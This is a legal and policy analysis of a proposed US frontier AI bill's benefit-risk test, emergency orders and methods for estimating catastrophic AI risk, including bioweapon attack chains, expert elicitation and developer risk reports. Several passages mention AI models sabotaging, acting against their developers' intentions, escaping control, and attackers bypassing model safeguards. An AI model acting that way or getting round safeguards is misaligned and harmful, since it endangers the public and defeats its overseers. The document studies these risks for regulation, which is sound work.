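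The bill has no express penalty for failing the test. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for not hiring an IVO, denying it access or not answering its reports. But a developer that received a failing report could reply with modest plans, publish the report and keep selling the model. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, found a similar gap in the June draft. He wrote that it was unclear what would happen if a developer's mitigations were inadequate, and doubted that courts would let an agency fill the gap by reading its rulemaking powers broadly. The July bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might require a developer to fix the problem, but an explicit duty in the statute would be safer.

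The bill preserves state laws that apply to everyone, so a person injured by the model could still sue for negligence and use a published failing report as evidence.

### Working the test on Case B

Case B has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the model's benefits are worth $800 million a year, the model fails by $200 million, and the developer would have to bring the yearly chance of an attack below 1 in 12.5 million for it to pass. A filter that halved the chance would cut the expected loss to $500 million. The model would then pass even if the filter blocked some legitimate research and reduced the benefits to users by $100 million.

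A popular product could be worth far more than that. If its benefits were $5 billion a year, the model in Case B would pass without a new filter. In Case A, where the expected loss is $600,000 a year, almost any commercial model would pass.

Because the test compares total benefits with total risks, it can require less than negligence law does, and it lets the developer of a more useful model leave more avoidable risk in place. Under the Hand formula, the developer in Case B would have to install a $2 million filter that removed $500 million of expected loss. Under the bill, the model already passes without the filter because it is worth $5 billion a year, and the IVO has to list only the corrections needed to reach an acceptable level.

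The bill also doesn't specify what the benefits should be compared with. Suppose users value the model at $5 billion a year but could get $4.5 billion of that value from a rival's product. The model passes if the IVO counts the whole $5 billion and fails if it counts only the $500 million that the model adds. The bill already excludes harm to which the developer doesn't "materially contribute" from the risks, so it would be consistent to exclude benefits that people would have had anyway, but the text doesn't require this. It also doesn't specify whether the developer's profits count, or whether benefits to users can offset a risk to people who never use the model.

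The word "ensure" also makes it unclear which estimate an IVO should use. Suppose its best estimate of the yearly chance is 1 in 10 million, but it can't rule out 1 in 1 million. At the higher figure the expected loss is $10 billion, and the $5 billion model fails. Safeguards adequate to *ensure* a favourable balance should arguably be adequate across the plausible range, so the IVO would have good reason to use the higher figure. The developer would reply that "anticipated" and "probability" mean best estimates should be used for both benefits and losses.

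### A small chance of an enormous benefit

Suppose the developer of the $800 million model claims it has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of leading to a medical discovery that saves a billion lives. By the arithmetic used for Case B, that chance is worth $1 billion a year, so the model passes, although it is no safer than before. Any yearly chance better than 1 in 50 million would have been enough.

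A critic could respond that there is a separate 1 in 10 million chance that the model escapes control and kills all eight billion people. That would add $8 billion to the expected loss, and the model would fail again.

| What the IVO counts | Benefits a year | Expected loss a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B alone | $0.8 billion | $1 billion | Fails |
| Case B with a filter that halves the risk | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion | Passes |
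| Case B and the medical discovery | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | Passes |
| Case B, the discovery and human extinction | $1.8 billion | $9 billion | Fails |
| The same, ignoring catastrophes less likely than 1 in 1 million | $1.8 billion | None | Passes |

Applied this way, the test favors whoever thinks of the larger outcome, even if that outcome is very unlikely. It can keep a useful model off the market because of a remote chance of disaster, or allow a dangerous one because of a remote chance of a cure.

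The wording leaves room to resist both. An IVO must take probability and magnitude "into consideration", which doesn't oblige it to multiply them or to give full weight to a figure nobody can support. A developer might also struggle to call a discovery "anticipated" when it is almost certain not to happen. But the bill refers to the probability of anticipated benefits, so it must allow for some uncertainty about them.

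Because the bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, the Under Secretary could do more by regulation, such as setting a time period for the estimates and requiring the same quality of evidence for a benefit such as a cure as for a catastrophe. The need is greater for benefits, because the bill provides for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks to advise on IVO licences but has no equivalent for benefits.

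### Whether small risks drop out before the weighing

The last row of the table depends on how a court reads "material" in the inherited definition, because the IVO weighs benefits only against risks that meet that definition. Under the floor reading, with a minimum of 1 in 1 million, the IVO excludes both Case B and the extinction scenario, so a model with any benefit passes. Under the importance reading, the IVO weighs the model's benefits against both scenarios.

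The benefit-risk test supports an argument against a high probability floor, and the state laws offer no equivalent argument. Congress would tell IVOs to consider probability when they weigh a risk. If the definition had already excluded unlikely risks, low probability would count twice, first to exclude some risks and then to discount the rest. A developer could answer that the two steps serve different purposes, because the definition determines which risks deserve an assessment, while the weighing accounts for the difference between a chance of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 100,000.

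That answer is coherent, but it makes the comparison lopsided, because benefits don't have to be "material". A 1 in 10 million chance of saving a billion people might count, while an equal chance of killing them would not. A court should hesitate to conclude that Congress wanted this unless the text clearly says so. The better reading is that the definition sets a very low minimum probability or none, and that the IVO takes improbability into account when it weighs benefits against risks.

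Another imbalance remains on any reading of "material". The IVO leaves out harms below the severity threshold, however likely they are, but counts benefits of any size.

### Emergency orders and "imminent" risk

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". "Present" and "impending" concern timing, so they add no minimum probability beyond any that "material" may set. The section on emergency orders doesn't mention the model's benefits.

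Read literally, "present" covers Case B, because the model is on the market and the risk exists today, even though the attack will almost certainly not happen this year. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend any released model with a catastrophic risk, and the word "imminent" would add nothing. Two provisions suggest a narrower meaning, in which the harm itself must be likely to happen soon. An IVO has to refer a model that fails the benefit-risk test "in a manner that poses" an imminent catastrophic risk, which implies that a model can fail without posing one. The Secretary may also skip advance notice when the risk is too imminent to allow time for it.

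Even then, the nearer of two dangers can be the less likely one. Suppose one model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in five years, after its developer adds a planned feature. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one this week, because someone has just published a way around its safeguards. "Impending" describes the second danger better, although the first is 5,000 times more likely.

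On the narrower reading, Case B wouldn't justify an order, because nothing suggests an attack is near. The Secretary would have a much stronger argument if the safeguards collapsed while a known group was trying to build a weapon.

The choice of reading also determines whether a model can pass the benefit-risk test and still be suspended. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. In Case B, a suspension of that length would prevent about 12 deaths on average, a benefit valued at $123 million, but would cost users about $616 million if the model's benefits were $5 billion a year. The literal reading would still permit the order. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. At an administrative hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, and a court can set aside a final order only on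 limited grounds, such as arbitrariness. A developer would therefore do better to challenge the evidence for a tiny probability than to argue that the probability is too low.

The bill would also replace improvised restrictions with emergency orders. Bullock recounts that on 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order. The narrower reading of "imminent" would shrink both the emergency power and this limit on officials, because an official who cited a more distant risk could argue that no emergency order was required.

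### From the June draft to the November revisions

The benefit-risk test first appeared in a discussion draft by the same two sponsors, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June. The July bill kept its wording almost unchanged but narrowed the risks that go into it:

| Element | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the harm | Harm "as a result of" the model's conduct | The developer's work "will materially contribute" |
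| Scope | No limit to one incident | A single incident |
| Publicly available information | Excluded only for help with weapons | Excluded generally |
| Failed safeguards | Always a critical safety incident | Not listed as an incident in themselves |
| Emergency orders | None | Yes |

A series of smaller poisonings could have counted as one catastrophe under the June wording but may not under July's. Each narrowing of the definition removes some risk from the comparison without changing the benefits, so the test became easier to pass even though its own wording stayed the same.

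The change to incident reporting matters in Case B, where the risk depends on the safeguards. If someone published a way around the safeguards, the June draft would have treated that failure as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Under the July bill, a very large developer's IVO might have to issue a supplemental report, but smaller developers have no IVO.

The sponsors also changed how the bill would displace state law. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July version would override state laws on fewer subjects, but with no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state rules immediately, while the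 market for IVOs would take years to set up. Until then, the developer in Case B could be free of state audit rules without yet having to meet the federal test.

On 19 November, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and announced that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Lawyers would be safer waiting for that text before relying on any change to the standard, because the July summary was imprecise. It put the threshold at "50+ deaths or serious injuries", although the bill requires more than 50, and it omitted "probability and magnitude" from its description of the benefit-risk test. Once the full text is out, they can check whether the updated bill keeps those words, whether failing the test has a legal consequence, and whether "imminent" still means "present or impending".

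### Who should do the weighing

ARI's president, Brad Carson, objects that the bill leaves AI companies to perform the cost-benefit analysis on releasing a high-risk model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. He is right about the first decision, because the developer uses its own framework to decide whether to deploy, and no IVO has to approve the model beforehand. Up to six months might pass before the next regular assessment, and in Case B six months of exposure has an expected loss of $500 million. An IVO can report sooner if new information undermines its earlier findings, but the developer will already have made the decision to deploy.

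Supporters have mostly praised the verification system rather than the formula. In statements collected in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Bullock called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting flaws. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI governance group Fathom, argued that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology, but that a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes can. His argument is more persuasive for frequent harms than for Case B, because an IVO that wrongly approved a model with a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of catastrophe would almost certainly never see an outcome that exposed the mistake.

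The consumer group Public Knowledge also backs the FRONTIER Act, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The group wants binding rules for frontier models during development, before release and in use. The bill covers all three stages, but its benefit-risk test is its least binding part because the test carries no penalty.

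### Other federal proposals

Senate negotiators have proposed a duty of care. If Congress gave that phrase its usual meaning in negligence law, a developer would have to take every precaution that was worth its cost, so it would have to install the $2 million filter in Case B no matter how valuable the model was. In other cases, a duty of care could be more lenient than the benefit-risk test. A developer that had taken every worthwhile precaution might be allowed to release a model whose remaining risk exceeded its benefits, unless the court treated withholding the model as a precaution too. Congress could enact both standards, which would require every worthwhile precaution and also prohibit releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeded its benefits.

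Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The consultant Neely (2026) reports in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures are essentially the same as SB 53's. If the draft also keeps SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material", judges would face the same dispute over whether those words set a minimum likelihood. Either way, the word "imminent" could exclude Case B. The government would also have to persuade a judge before it could block a release, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the order later. Neely expects the proposal's strength to depend on the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof.

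Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the draft would in effect make Commerce the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. The draft's focus on imminent risk follows the position Anthropic took on SB 1047 in 2024.

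On the day Trahan released her revisions, three other House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An outline has no operative definitions for a court to apply, so how the Act treats small probabilities will depend on the bill that follows.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The US House of Representatives referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and other committees on the day it was introduced. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it.

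## Estimating the probability

The probabilities in Cases A and B are given, but a real assessor has to estimate the probability of an event, and counting past events doesn't help much. If an attack happens once a year on average, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three years. Three years without an attack therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one a year, which is 1,000 times the rate in Case A and 10 million times the rate in Case B. Assessors therefore break the event into steps and ask experts to estimate the numbers that can't be measured. Most developers use a simpler method, setting a threshold for what a model can do and publishing no probability.

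### Multiplying the steps of an attack

The table divides Case B into five steps. The case and its figures are invented, and each figure assumes that the steps above it have already happened.

| Step | Chance | Running total for one year |
|---|---|---|
| A group seriously tries to build a pandemic weapon with the model | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 10 |
| It gets past the developer's safeguards | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
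| It produces a working pathogen with the model's help | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500,000 |
| It releases the pathogen | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| The outbreak kills a billion people | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |

An assessor who stopped at the second row would report 1 in 10,000, the chance that an attacker gets dangerous help, rather than the chance of the harm that the laws cover. The last row gives only the chance of a billion deaths, because Case B leaves out smaller outbreaks for simplicity. The statutory definition covers any incident with more than 50 casualties. If nine in ten releases caused that many, the yearly chance of a qualifying incident would be about 1 in 1.1 million, nine times the chance of a billion deaths.

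Assessors often make the mistake of multiplying averages. Imagine that nine groups in ten are novices who never get past the safeguards and could not produce a pathogen. The remaining tenth are skilled, with a 1 in 100 chance of getting past the safeguards and a 1 in 5 chance of success in the laboratory. Averaged over all groups, those chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, as in the table, and multiplying them gives 1 in 50,000. But only skilled groups get past the safeguards, so the right calculation is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/5, or 1 in 5,000. The yearly chance in Case B would then be 1 in 1 million, ten times the figure in the table.

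The evidence is better for some rows than for others. Testers can attack the safeguards, but they need about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Real attackers may also use methods the testers never tried, and once someone publishes a working method, every later group can copy it. The number of groups that will try is much harder to estimate because it depends on what people want to do.

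Errors in the five figures also compound. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, and all the errors ran in the same direction, the total would be wrong by a factor of 243. Case B's chance could then be as high as 1 in 41,000 or as low as 1 in 2.4 billion. Independent errors would partly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about twelvefold. This method is therefore better for comparing safeguards than for estimating the total probability. A filter that halves the number of attackers who get through will halve the final probability, whatever the other figures are, but the number of lives or dollars it saves still depends on the total.

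### What the trial of 153 novices measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on the kind of laboratory work in the third row. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without protocols, and had to identify the materials they needed. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without chatbots. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

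The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 AI users did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold.

Other measures favoured AI. AI users had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, against 55 per cent of the internet group. That difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely,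 with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The trial was too small for a developer to cite its main result as proof that its model adds nothing to the risk. It doesn't show a large effect either. If an attacker had a 1 in 50 chance of producing a pathogen without AI, the pooled estimate would raise that chance to about 1 in 35, and the top of the range would raise it to about 1 in 19. Those changes are small compared with the uncertainty about how many groups will try. The law also counts only the risk that the model adds, which is roughly 30 per cent of the resulting total if the increase is 1.4-fold.

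The trial is weak evidence about the models on sale in December 2026, which are far more capable. Participants struggled to assemble DNA partly because the 2025 models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents, a weakness later models may not share. The trial also tested novices, so it cannot show how much a model would help a trained biologist. Nor can it show whether easier access to help would lead more people to try.

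### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Expert judgement usually has to supply the number of attackers and the scale of the damage. In a Delphi study, experts give their estimates separately, discuss where they disagree and then estimate again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The researchers built nine attack models, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for one of the attacks. For the others, the researchers experimented with language models simulating experts. They then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges and combined them to produce a spread of possible totals.

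In seven of the nine models, AI available at the time already increased the expected damage. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the AI abilities in question became more advanced. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more certain about it, which is a reason to be wary of using them in place of human experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that other experts could see precisely where they disagree.

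A lawyer would need the chance of a single qualifying incident causing more than $1 billion in damage. These models mainly estimate expected damage per year, so even an accurate version would not directly provide that probability. A thousand attacks that each cost $2 million would cause $2 billion in damage, yet none would come near the $1 billion threshold for a single incident. Estimating the chance of an incident above that threshold requires looking at the extreme end of the damage distribution, not its average. The state laws also count a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while these models are about people who use AI as a tool.

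The way an assessor combines expert answers can matter as much as the answers. Three experts might put a yearly risk at 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 30, because the highest figure dominates it. Their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average is the right probability to use in a decision if each expert is equally likely to be right, though the geometric mean better describes the typical opinion. Unless the assessor also reports the method and the separate answers, the choice of method can move a risk across a legal cut-off without anyone noticing.

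### Capability thresholds in place of a probability

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the non-profit evaluator METR compared developers' published safety policies in August 2024 and found that all of them used capability thresholds, such as a model's potential to help someone develop a biological weapon. When a model approaches a threshold, the developer strengthens security and controls on use. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and xAI's framework of August 2025 relied partly on benchmark scores.

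OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework adopts the words "foreseeable and material" and applies them to risks that include "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. That wording leaves out serious injuries, so an attack that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet SB 53's threshold but not the framework's example.

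The framework then translates the definition into tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Few people had access to a capable chatbot in 2021, so this baseline suits SB 53, whose exclusion for public information doesn't cover the output of rival models. A model reaches the top tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

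OpenAI states that it estimates the probability of harm from these weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its sections on risk assessment give no figure for any of these probabilities and no maximum that it would accept. According to those sections, the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Like the test in the first draft of SB 1047, this rule is cautious about what a model can do, but it does not establish how likely an attack is.

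Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a similar threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Once a model crosses it, the policy recommends that the developer make a "strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy doesn't define "significantly" with a number. It also states that it does not use the statutory meaning of "catastrophic risk" and reserves the phrase for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Case A, with 60 deaths, would not qualify. An auditor therefore can't treat a low rating under this policy as a finding that no catastrophic risk exists under SB 53. Anthropic covers the Californian law in a separate Frontier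 Compliance Framework, which also sorts capabilities into tiers.

A threshold is useful because testers can check it before release and a second laboratory can repeat the test. But it covers roughly one row of the chain. For example, two models might give equally good help with a weapon, even though one is open to a billion users and the other to ten vetted laboratories. Murray and colleagues object that a developer who never measures the risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce that risk, or show that they are sufficient. A capability result can support a finding that a model "could pose" a catastrophic risk, but a court can't determine from it whether Case B's chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

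### What "very low" tells a reader

Developers publish overall risk ratings in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from their help with known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". It rated the risk from automated research "very low", though the company acknowledged that it had no "consensus on a specific likelihood".

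Anthropic gave priority to kinds of sabotage that could increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50 per cent or more. That figure is a relative increase, not an estimate of the likelihood itself. The report doesn't specify the starting point, so the increase could be from 1 in 100 to 1.5 in 100, or from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million.

People attach very different numbers to such words. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, gave a well-known example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 the office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about 65 per cent, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

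Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how ordinary readers interpret the UN climate panel's likelihood phrases in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). The panel defines each phrase numerically. For example, "very unlikely" means a chance below 10 per cent. Readers gave the phrases less extreme values than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied widely. Those interpretations improved when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

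A printed range helps only if it is narrow enough for the decision. The climate panel's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1 per cent. Cases A and B would both get that label, even though Case A is 10,000 times more likely than Case B.

Changes in label are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it still rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as "very low". In August 2026 it raised the rating to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider can't tell whether the company's estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

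*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how Anthropic reached the August rating. The company divided the risk into parts and treated each as the probability of a kind of misalignment, times the expected harm, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. Its arguments supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it was uncertain about them. thezvi agrees with raising the rating, although he finds several of the arguments weak and doubts that anyone can measure these quantities.

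METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the company's reasoning about automated research in the February report did not adequately support the rating of "very low". Reaching that conclusion did not require showing that the risk was high. The rating could still be correct, but a weak argument gives readers little reason to rely on it.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

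A flaw in the reasoning matters most when the estimate is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the chance of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. To get the actual chance, an assessor has to add the risk that remains if the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means the argument is sound. Suppose Case B's figure of 1 in 10 million comes from an analysis with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the yearly risk would be 1 in 100 if it were wrong. The possibility of error then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, to the yearly risk. That is a hundred times the original estimate, so the overall figure is also about 1 in 100,000. The expected loss rises from 100 deaths a year to about 10,000.

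The same doubt would raise Case A's probability only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.01 in 1,000.

The result for Case B depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be if the analysis failed:

| Chance that the analysis is wrong | Yearly risk if it is wrong | Overall yearly risk in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 9.9 million |
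| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |

The rows with 1 in 10,000 assume that the only possible mistake is about the safeguards, since 1 in 10,000 is the chance of the attack without them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong about the safeguards doubles the estimate, and a 1 in 100 chance raises it above one in a million. An opponent who wants to raise the chance of the attack itself to 1 in 100 can't justify that figure by the alarming total it produces, and would have to identify a deeper mistake, such as a wrong belief about how many groups are trying to build a weapon or how easily they could do it.

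Ord and colleagues collected evidence from other fields on how often careful analyses are wrong. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11 per cent of the statistical results. Many of these errors were harmless, and the rates don't transfer directly to AI risk assessments, but they suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic for a new field with few established methods.

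Ord and colleagues recommend looking for errors in the general theory, the particular model built from it and the calculations. If an assessor is 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 99 per cent sure of the model and 99.9 per cent sure of the calculations, the chance of at least one flaw is about 1.2 per cent. Averaging skilled and unskilled attackers is an error in the model, so checking the calculations would not reveal it.

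Doubt about a very low estimate usually raises the combined figure, because an estimate of 1 in 10 million can fall very little but rise a great deal. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept that an error could just as easily make the true risk lower. They also argue that reassurance is possible even though no argument is perfect, because a separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the doubt. If two independent analyses each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both would be wrong only once in a million cases. Case B's overall risk would then return to about 1 in 9 million, even if the risk were 1 in 100 when both analyses failed. In practice, two teams that use the same safeguard tests and the same assumptions about attackers are not independent, so the second report reduces the doubt much less.

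Courts may have to deal with the same problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk. The paper argues that when an estimate is that small, the chance that it is wrong is much larger. A judge would learn more by asking how the physicist reached the number and what would follow if a step were wrong than from the number itself. The same questions apply to a developer who presents Case B's estimate of 1 in 10 million.

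### Forecasts that are not small

Some people who study AI put the danger far above anything in Case A or Case B. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Spread evenly over the decade, that is about 1 per cent a year, or 10,000 times a floor of one in a million.

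More sceptical forecasters give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022, reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-range questions, was 0.38 per cent. Both figures predate ChatGPT. Over 78 years, 0.38 per cent averages about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly 50 times one in a million, so even on that estimate a one-in-a-million floor would not exclude AI risk as a whole.

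Other sceptics reject the estimates altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no record of similar events to count and no tested theory from which to derive the risk. On that view, the estimates measure how worried people are. The spread of estimates gives this view some support, since Hubinger's yearly figure is about 200 times the superforecasters'.

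*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without any large statistical trials to support them. Decision-makers often have only rough expert judgements, and doing nothing is also a choice. The paper adds that the usual worry about letting tiny probabilities dominate a decision doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that people claim are "very far from tiny". This is a good reason not to discard the forecasts, but it doesn't show that a regulator should give each of them full weight. The *Challenger* engineers also knew their rocket far better than anyone knows the AI systems of the next decade.

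A larger difficulty is that these forecasts and the laws concern different events. Hubinger's estimate covers every developer and every model built over ten years, while SB 53 and the EU Act concern the risk from a particular developer's models. Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk, so most of the danger in that forecast presumably comes from systems that don't exist yet. A developer could fairly make this point about a model already on sale, but to bring its share of a 1 per cent yearly risk below one in a million, it would have to show that the model accounts for less than one ten-thousandth of the total. That may be possible for a model with weak capabilities and strong safeguards, but it would be much harder if the model is helping the company build its next one.

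## Deciding whether a very small probability counts

Once an assessor has a defensible estimate, someone has to decide whether a chance as small as 1 in 10 million should affect what the developer does. Philosophers and safety regulators were arguing about this long before anyone wrote a frontier AI law. Their arguments show what else a judge accepts by choosing one reading or the other of "material" in a California statute, but they can't establish which reading is correct.

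### Arguments for ignoring tiny probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (Beckstead and Thomas, *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, 2020). In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton uses two puzzles to defend a modern version of this view.

In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on without limit. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite, although the player has a three-in-four chance of getting $4 or less. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you with some enormous reward. The argument then goes:

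1. Anyone who maximises expected value must pay any price to play the game, and must hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough.
2. That person will almost certainly end up poor and have nothing to show for it.
3. A good rule for making decisions would not lead there.
4. Decision-makers should therefore treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake.

The puzzles show that maximising expected value without limit causes trouble, but a floor is only one possible remedy. A person could also cap the value of any reward, or refuse to believe the mugger without evidence. The argument has some force in Case B. A developer that spent $1 billion a year on prevention would spend $100 billion over a century, and there is a 99.999 per cent chance that no attack would have happened anyway. But the mugger offers only a story, whereas the forecast in Case B is based on what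 the model can do and how often its safeguards fail.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that people who ignore probabilities below some floor should still give priority to the distant future. She calls this practice of ignoring tiny probabilities "probability discounting".

Regulators have used floors for decades. In *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the law professor Matthew Adler collects American examples. The Environmental Protection Agency did not require an abandoned waste site to be cleaned up if the site added less than 1 in 1 million to a heavily exposed person's lifetime risk of cancer. The workplace safety agency OSHA did not regulate a carcinogen if the risk over a working life was well below 1 in 1,000. Engineers designed many levees for the flood that has a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded each year, and so ignored the larger floods that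 do the most damage. Adler's definition also covers tests expressed in words, such as "reasonably certain" not to cause harm. "Material" would be such a test under the floor reading.

Adler doubts that these cut-offs have a principled basis. For a perfectly rational official who wants the best expected result, the value of a policy depends on any outcome O in this way:

Value = P(O) × (value if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × (value if it doesn't)

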